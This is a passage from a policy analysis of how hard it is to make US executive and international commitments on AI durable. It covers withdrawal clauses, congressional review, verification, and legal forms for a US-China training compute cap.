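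Nobody stopped the president from leaving the TikTok ban unenforced, because US courts presume that such decisions belong to the executive, and few people could show that TikTok's survival had injured them. An AI law that relied on the Commerce Department to block dangerous models would have the same weakness. Promising other countries to enforce a law does not necessarily prevent this. In February 2025 the president ordered a 180-day pause on new investigations under the 1977 law against bribing foreign officials, although the United States had promised by treaty to punish such bribes.

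Funding is just as important. The amended AI Act promises the AI Office "adequate resources", but only "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the amount depends on each year's budget. SB 53 would create a public computing cluster for researchers, but that provision takes effect only once California's legislature funds it. Even money that Congress has approved may not be spent. In September 2025, the Supreme Court let the administration keep withholding $4 billion in foreign aid until the authority to spend it expired.

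Some statutes let the executive delay or limit what they require. In 1995 Congress required the US embassy in Israel to move to Jerusalem by 1999, but let the president postpone the move for six months at a time to protect national security. Presidents of both parties used that waiver for 18 years. The 2026 changes to the EU's AI Act include a milder version of this power. The Commission must identify cases where other EU laws already give equal protection, and it can limit the act's duties for high-risk AI systems in those cases. Parliament or the member governments can veto its choices within three months.

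A president can also weaken a law by removing the people who carry it out. After President Trump fired a member of the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had too few members to decide cases for most of that year, even though the labour laws had not changed. Now that the Supreme Court has ended job protection for FTC commissioners, Congress has little chance of shielding an AI regulator from similar firings. The three current proposals would put the regulator in a department whose head the president can already dismiss at will.

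State laws are safer from these methods because no president can fire California's attorney general or cut the office's budget. Whether these laws last depends on the state's own politics and on Congress not overriding them.

Companies that violate a statute while it goes unenforced can still be penalized later, because the statute remains in force. If a president revokes an executive order, a successor can issue a new one but generally cannot punish what companies did in between. The federal government usually has five years to seek a civil penalty, which is longer than a presidential term, and the AI Office has five years to act on violations by the AI systems it supervises. When the Justice Department stopped enforcing the TikTok law, it sent Apple and Google letters assuring them that they would face no liability for carrying the app. The companies wanted that assurance because a later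 attorney general could have read the statute differently.

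## Ways to make an executive commitment harder to undo

Negotiators can give an international AI agreement some of a statute's durability by making withdrawal slow, public or damaging to the country that leaves. They can get permission from Congress before they negotiate, write strict exit terms, tie each side's benefits to inspections, or pair the agreement with domestic laws that stay in force if it ends.

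### Agreements that Congress authorises in advance

Before 2018, British police who wanted a suspect's emails from an American company had to go through the US government or courts. American and foreign officials found this inefficient, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cross-Border Data Sharing Under the CLOUD Act*. The CLOUD Act lets the executive branch make agreements that allow foreign police to send orders directly to American companies. Britain's agreement took effect in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024.

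The U.S. Code sets out the procedure:

1. The Attorney General, with the Secretary of State's agreement, certifies that the partner's laws protect privacy and that the agreement contains the required terms. For example, foreign police may not target anyone in the United States, and each order must name a specific person, account or device.
2. The Attorney General sends the agreement to Congress within seven days.
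3. The agreement can take effect after 180 days unless Congress enacts a joint resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so Congress would usually need two thirds of each house.
4. The Attorney General reviews the certification every five years. If it is not renewed, the agreement no longer meets the act's requirements, and companies lose the legal permission that came with it.

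Nobody can challenge the certification in court, but the act does much less to protect these agreements from a change of president. It controls how the United States enters them but does not restrict how a president leaves them, and an attorney general who disliked one could let the certification lapse. Congress can also change the terms for everyone, as Senator Ron Wyden proposed in 2025 in the *Global Trust in American Online Services Act*.

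Nuclear cooperation agreements go through a similar process under section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act. The partner must accept nine conditions, such as keeping American material out of weapons, and the president must find that the agreement poses no unreasonable risk to US security. The 2026 agreement with Saudi Arabia has completed nearly all of this process. According to the Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, President Trump made the required finding on 16 July, the two countries' energy ministers signed on 20 and 22 July, and the administration sent the text to Congress on 24 August.

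Two committees then had 30 days to review the agreement, and the full Congress had another 60. Long recesses don't count, so the review lasts well over three months. An agreement that meets all nine conditions takes effect if Congress does nothing. If the president exempts it from any of them, Congress must vote to approve it. Senators Jeff Merkley and Ed Markey introduced a resolution to block the deal, as Merkley's office announced on 15 October in *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026). On 1 December they expected a vote within days (Zengerle, *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, 2026). Two days later, AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) still predicted that the agreement would take effect that month, but said the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

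Because inaction by Congress counts as approval, this kind of review can produce an agreement that few members feel responsible for. In an issue brief of 30 November urging senators to vote the deal down, the Arms Control Association complained that Congress had held no public hearings and that key documents were still classified. In March, Markey and six colleagues had proposed a bill, *S. 4243* (2026), that would have required Congress to approve any nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia by a vote before it took effect.

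Congress has used both defaults and has also applied this kind of review to nonbinding deals (Congressional Research Service, 2023). The Iran nuclear deal survived such a review under a 2015 law, but President Trump still withdrew the United States from it in 2018.

An agreement that passes review can also go unused. The day after announcing the Saudi deal, Trump posted that it was "totally subject to" Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab countries recognised Israel, although the deal's text contains no such condition. Congress approved a nuclear agreement with China in 1985 but required a presidential certification about China's conduct before exports could begin, and no president gave it until 1998.

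AI negotiators could directly copy Section 123's use of duties that continue even if the United States and its partner stop cooperating. Material and equipment that the United States supplies must stay under international safeguards permanently, and the United States can demand their return if a partner without nuclear weapons tests a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement. An agreement to sell advanced chips could likewise limit how buyers use them even after the agreement ends.

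A training cap would need more from Congress than either of these laws provides. The CLOUD Act lifts a restriction on American companies and section 123 makes exports possible, whereas a cap would impose a new domestic restriction. Congress would therefore have to give an agency the power to license or stop large training runs, as the draft SAFE AI Act would. Congress would also have to decide which terms every agreement must contain, such as equal limits and inspections for the partner.

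The review would also have to be faster, since companies can release several models in 180 days. The CLOUD Act treats any revision as a new agreement, with a fresh certification and a 90-day wait, which would not suit a cap that officials expect to adjust often. Congress would do better to let them change the cap within set limits. It could also require a vote before the United States withdraws, although the executive branch would probably call that unconstitutional, as it did with the notice rule for the Open Skies Treaty.

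### Exit terms

American law does little to control withdrawal, so an agreement's exit clause matters a great deal. Some clauses, like the International Monetary Fund's, let members leave at any time, while the Energy Charter Treaty protects existing investments for 20 years after a country withdraws.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examined the exit terms of major arms control and environmental treaties. The terms mostly covered a single country leaving early, and none set criteria for ending the treaty altogether, such as a test of whether the danger had passed. An AI agreement would also need criteria for ending, because its members would presumably want to resume development once it was safe.

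| Agreement | Intended duration | Notice to withdraw | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, later made indefinite | 3 months | North Korea announced its exit in 1993 and again in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
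| New START, 2010 | 10 years, plus up to 5 | 3 months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Nuclear weapons ban treaty, 2017 | Unlimited | 12 months | Nobody has left |
| Finke's proposal for AI | 5 years, plus 2 if the parties agree | 4 months | Proposal |
| Draft superintelligence agreement, 2025 | Unlimited | 12 months, and surrender of AI chips | Proposal |

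Finke recommends a five-year limit on training compute. During that time, a new organisation would work out what progress in safety should allow members to relax the limit. If members could not agree on those conditions, they could extend the limit for two years or let it end. The weakness is that one large member could end the limit by rejecting both the conditions and the extension. Finke also concedes that companies expecting the agreement to lapse could spend its final months preparing to speed up.

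The four-month notice period is meant to let members leave in time to stay ahead if a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. Four months is the 28th percentile among 86 agreements studied in *Exit, No Exit* (Koremenos and Nau, 2010), so most of those agreements required longer notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of catching up.

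*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty that would be hard to leave. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which holds that superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It has no end date, and a country that leaves must give 12 months' notice and use that time to remove or permanently disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment. If the country later tries to build superintelligence, the remaining members may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

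Finke's notice period is short so that members can respond to an outsider, while the draft's is long so that the other members can disarm the country that is leaving. The draft's terms would deter a small country, but they would also require the United States or China to help dismantle its own AI industry after deciding to stop cooperating, which is hard to imagine. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the threat of sanctions did not keep North Korea from leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

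Both proposals allow withdrawal only because of "extraordinary events", a phrase from nuclear treaties, but in those treaties the country that wants to leave decides what counts as extraordinary. President George W. Bush cited the threat of missiles from terrorists and rogue states when he left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and Russia could not overrule him. A country can also dispute how much notice it must give. North Korea halted its first withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty one day before the three-month notice period ended, and in 2003 it claimed that it had to give only one more day's notice. Russia avoided the notice period in New START by suspending the treaty instead of withdrawing, although the treaty had no procedure for suspension.

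A notice period is useful only if inspections continue until it ends. Otherwise the departing country can start restricted work early, and the others have little warning of how far it has got.

### Verification and reciprocal steps

Verification makes it harder to abandon a commitment unnoticed. Russia stopped American inspections under New START in August 2022, and in January 2023 the State Department formally reported that Russia was violating the treaty. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) compared five arms control and export arrangements and concluded that inspections had been vital to the nuclear and chemical ones. They also report that after Russia suspended New START, both countries said they would keep to its warhead limits, but without inspections it was harder for either to confirm that the other was doing so.

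The superintelligence draft relies on several overlapping checks. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Investigators would look for hidden chips through sales records, satellite images and electricity use. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Members would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

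The draft's rule for surprise inspections has a serious flaw. Each inspection needs a consensus of the agreement's Executive Council, which starts with only two members, the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better rule, under which an inspection requested by one member goes ahead unless three quarters of the governing council votes to stop it. Even so, no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because accusing another country so publicly has its own drawbacks.

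Inspections can show who broke an agreement, but they do not penalize the country that broke it. International inspectors confirmed that Iran was still complying with the nuclear deal when the United States left. The deal had a strong penalty for Iranian violations, known as snapback, but no equivalent for the United States. If a participant complained of an Iranian violation, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that resolution, so Russia and China could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany used snapback in 2025, and the UN sanctions returned that September.

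A more balanced AI agreement would give each government something it would lose by leaving. For example, Washington could license some chip exports as long as China admitted inspectors, and Beijing could do the same with materials that American chipmakers need. Either side could then respond by refusing to issue more licences, without having to win a case or pass sanctions.

Governments could also build up to a cap in stages, so that neither has to trust the other with much at the start. Scher and colleagues outline a path that begins with a joint declaration, adds secure communication channels and yearly confidential reports on important AI systems, then moves to advance notice of major training runs, trials of verification methods and finally a cap. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to establish would be an early step on that path. But governments lose little by stopping at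 an early stage, so the first steps are also the easiest to abandon.

The most forceful option is to build a penalty for leaving into AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that new chips could require regular approval from several governments to keep running, so a country that left would soon be unable to use them. This would strongly discourage leaving, but it would also let each government shut down the others' data centres in an unrelated crisis. The approval mechanism would also have to withstand determined attempts to remove it. Finke assumes that no such system will exist and that reputation will be the main reason to comply.

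### Laws and contracts that outlive the deal

A domestic law can stay in force even if the United States leaves the matching international agreement. In December 2020 Congress passed a law to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, the greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. The United States had not yet joined the Kigali Amendment, the international agreement to do the same thing, and the Senate did not approve it until September 2022. If a president withdrew from the Kigali Amendment, American companies would still have to follow the 2020 law. Many of them had supported the law because they already sold replacements.

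Parallel laws could work the same way for AI. Each country would pass its own limit and penalties, as the superintelligence draft requires for banned research, and the agreement would commit them to keeping those laws consistent. It is difficult to decide whether the American limit should continue if China drops its own. Congress could make the American limit depend on a yearly finding that China was complying. That would reassure lawmakers but let a president end the limit by refusing to make the finding. A law without that condition would last longer but be much harder to pass.

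The government could also sign a contract with a lab, offering federal land or cheap electricity for ten years in return for staying under the cap. If a later administration broke the contract, the lab could sue for damages. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to savings banks, even though Congress had changed the law that the promises depended on.

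But a lab that wanted to exceed the cap would be glad to release the government from such a contract. The arrangement would last only if somebody who wanted the cap could enforce it. The European data-transfer clauses have lasted partly because they give rights to people outside the contract. A compute contract could give similar rights to a foreign safety institute or the lab's insurer, though few governments or companies would volunteer for that.

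### A compute cap in four legal forms

Suppose that in June 2027 the American and Chinese presidents agree that no developer in either country may train a model with more than 10²⁷ calculations, ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order. Any binding form of the deal requires six months' notice to withdraw. An American lab has already bought the chips for a training run three times the limit, and it sues. In one scenario, the American president who signed the deal changes course in early 2028. In another, that president keeps the deal, but a successor who campaigned against it takes office on 20 January 2029.

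| Legal form | The lab sues | The signer changes course in 2028 | A new president takes office in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | Nothing to challenge if the cap is voluntary; the lab probably wins if it is compulsory | Ends at once | Ends on the first day |
| Sole executive agreement | The lab probably wins, and the United States may be in breach | Ends after six months, though enforcement can stop sooner | Ends in July 2029 |
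| Agreement authorised by Congress | The lab probably loses | Agreement ends after six months; the domestic law stays | Agreement ends in July 2029; the domestic law stays |
| Treaty | Depends on whether Congress has passed a law to carry it out | May never be ratified | Ends in July 2029 if ratified; can be abandoned by letter if not |

Under the joint statement, the president can either ask the labs to respect the cap or order them to. If the White House only asks, a court has little to review, but a lab can start its run whenever it likes. If the Commerce Department orders a lab to stop, the lab can show an injury and argue that no statute allows the order. The lab would probably win, for the same reason the steel companies beat Truman.

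Making the promise binding as a sole executive agreement strengthens China's position more than the US government's. The president would still lack a clear power to cap training at home, and a judge is unlikely to find one in a deal that the president made alone. If a lab challenged the cap in court, won, and trained its model, the United States would have broken the agreement, and China could suspend its own cap in response. If nobody sued and a new president gave notice of withdrawal on Inauguration Day, the notice clause would give China until 20 July 2029 to prepare, but the president could tell officials to stop enforcing the US cap on Inauguration Day itself.

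In the third version, Congress passes a law in early 2027 that authorises the agreement and requires a licence for any run above the cap. The lab could no longer argue that the president had acted without authority. It would have to challenge the law itself, perhaps by claiming that training a model is a form of speech, and it would probably lose.

A president who opposed the cap could leave the agreement after six months but would need Congress to repeal the licensing law. Granting every licence would be easier than getting the law repealed. Congress could prevent this by writing the numerical cap into the law and allowing few exceptions. The president could then refuse to enforce the law, but a lab that relied on that refusal would risk penalties under a later administration.

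The treaty would be most likely to fail before it took effect. The president would need 67 votes if all 100 senators voted, and the treaty might still be pending when the next president took office. Even after the Senate approved it, the president who signed it could decide not to ratify it. A ratified treaty would still need a domestic law to impose penalties on the lab, so it would be no more enforceable in court than the version authorised by Congress, and less enforceable without such a law. Treaties have ended much less often than executive agreements in Nyarko's data, but mainly because presidents tend to choose treaties for promises they intend to keep.

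None of these choices in Washington would make China's promise more durable. The risk there is that the leadership changes its mind or cheats, since a Chinese lab has little prospect of defeating the government in court over such a cap and no election will bring an opponent of the deal to power. The United States would therefore depend on inspections and on having something China wants that it could withhold.

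### The argument for keeping exit easy

A durable agreement is desirable only if its terms are good, and nobody knows the right terms for AI. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed proposals to regulate AI above a certain amount of training compute. The proposed thresholds ran from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ calculations, a 10,000-fold range. If negotiators had made one of those numbers permanent, they could easily have banned harmless models or missed dangerous ones.

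Even a well-chosen cap on computing power goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, then after five years a lab could legally train a model that would have needed 3⁵ = 243 times the cap when the agreement began. Scholefield and colleagues cite one recommendation to revise thresholds as often as every couple of months. The cap could also become too strict if researchers learned how to build powerful models safely, and Finke warns that people who benefit from the limits might then work to keep them.

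Easy exit can also persuade governments to join. Finke expects them to prefer an agreement they can leave if their view of AI changes, and thinks they are more likely to cheat on one that leaves them too little freedom. The Non-Proliferation Treaty supports this argument. West Germany and Italy were among the countries that objected to a permanent treaty in the 1960s, so the negotiators settled on 25 years. In 1995, after seeing how the treaty worked, the members extended it indefinitely.

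But easy exit also lowers the value of the promise. China would have little reason to cancel a large training run in return for an American commitment that could end the next day, and it would probably keep its chips and staff ready to resume. The United States would do the same. Both countries would then be prepared to race as soon as either became suspicious, which is what the cap was meant to prevent.

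Rapid AI progress is a better reason to revise an agreement's terms often than to let countries leave quickly. An agreement can combine a long notice period with a cap that experts revise every few months. The superintelligence draft tries to do this by letting its technical body change definitions and methods unless the Executive Council objects, while changes to the main text need the council's consensus. But either of the two original members could veto a revision. Better training methods weaken a fixed cap every year, so either could loosen the limits by blocking every update, without giving notice of withdrawal.
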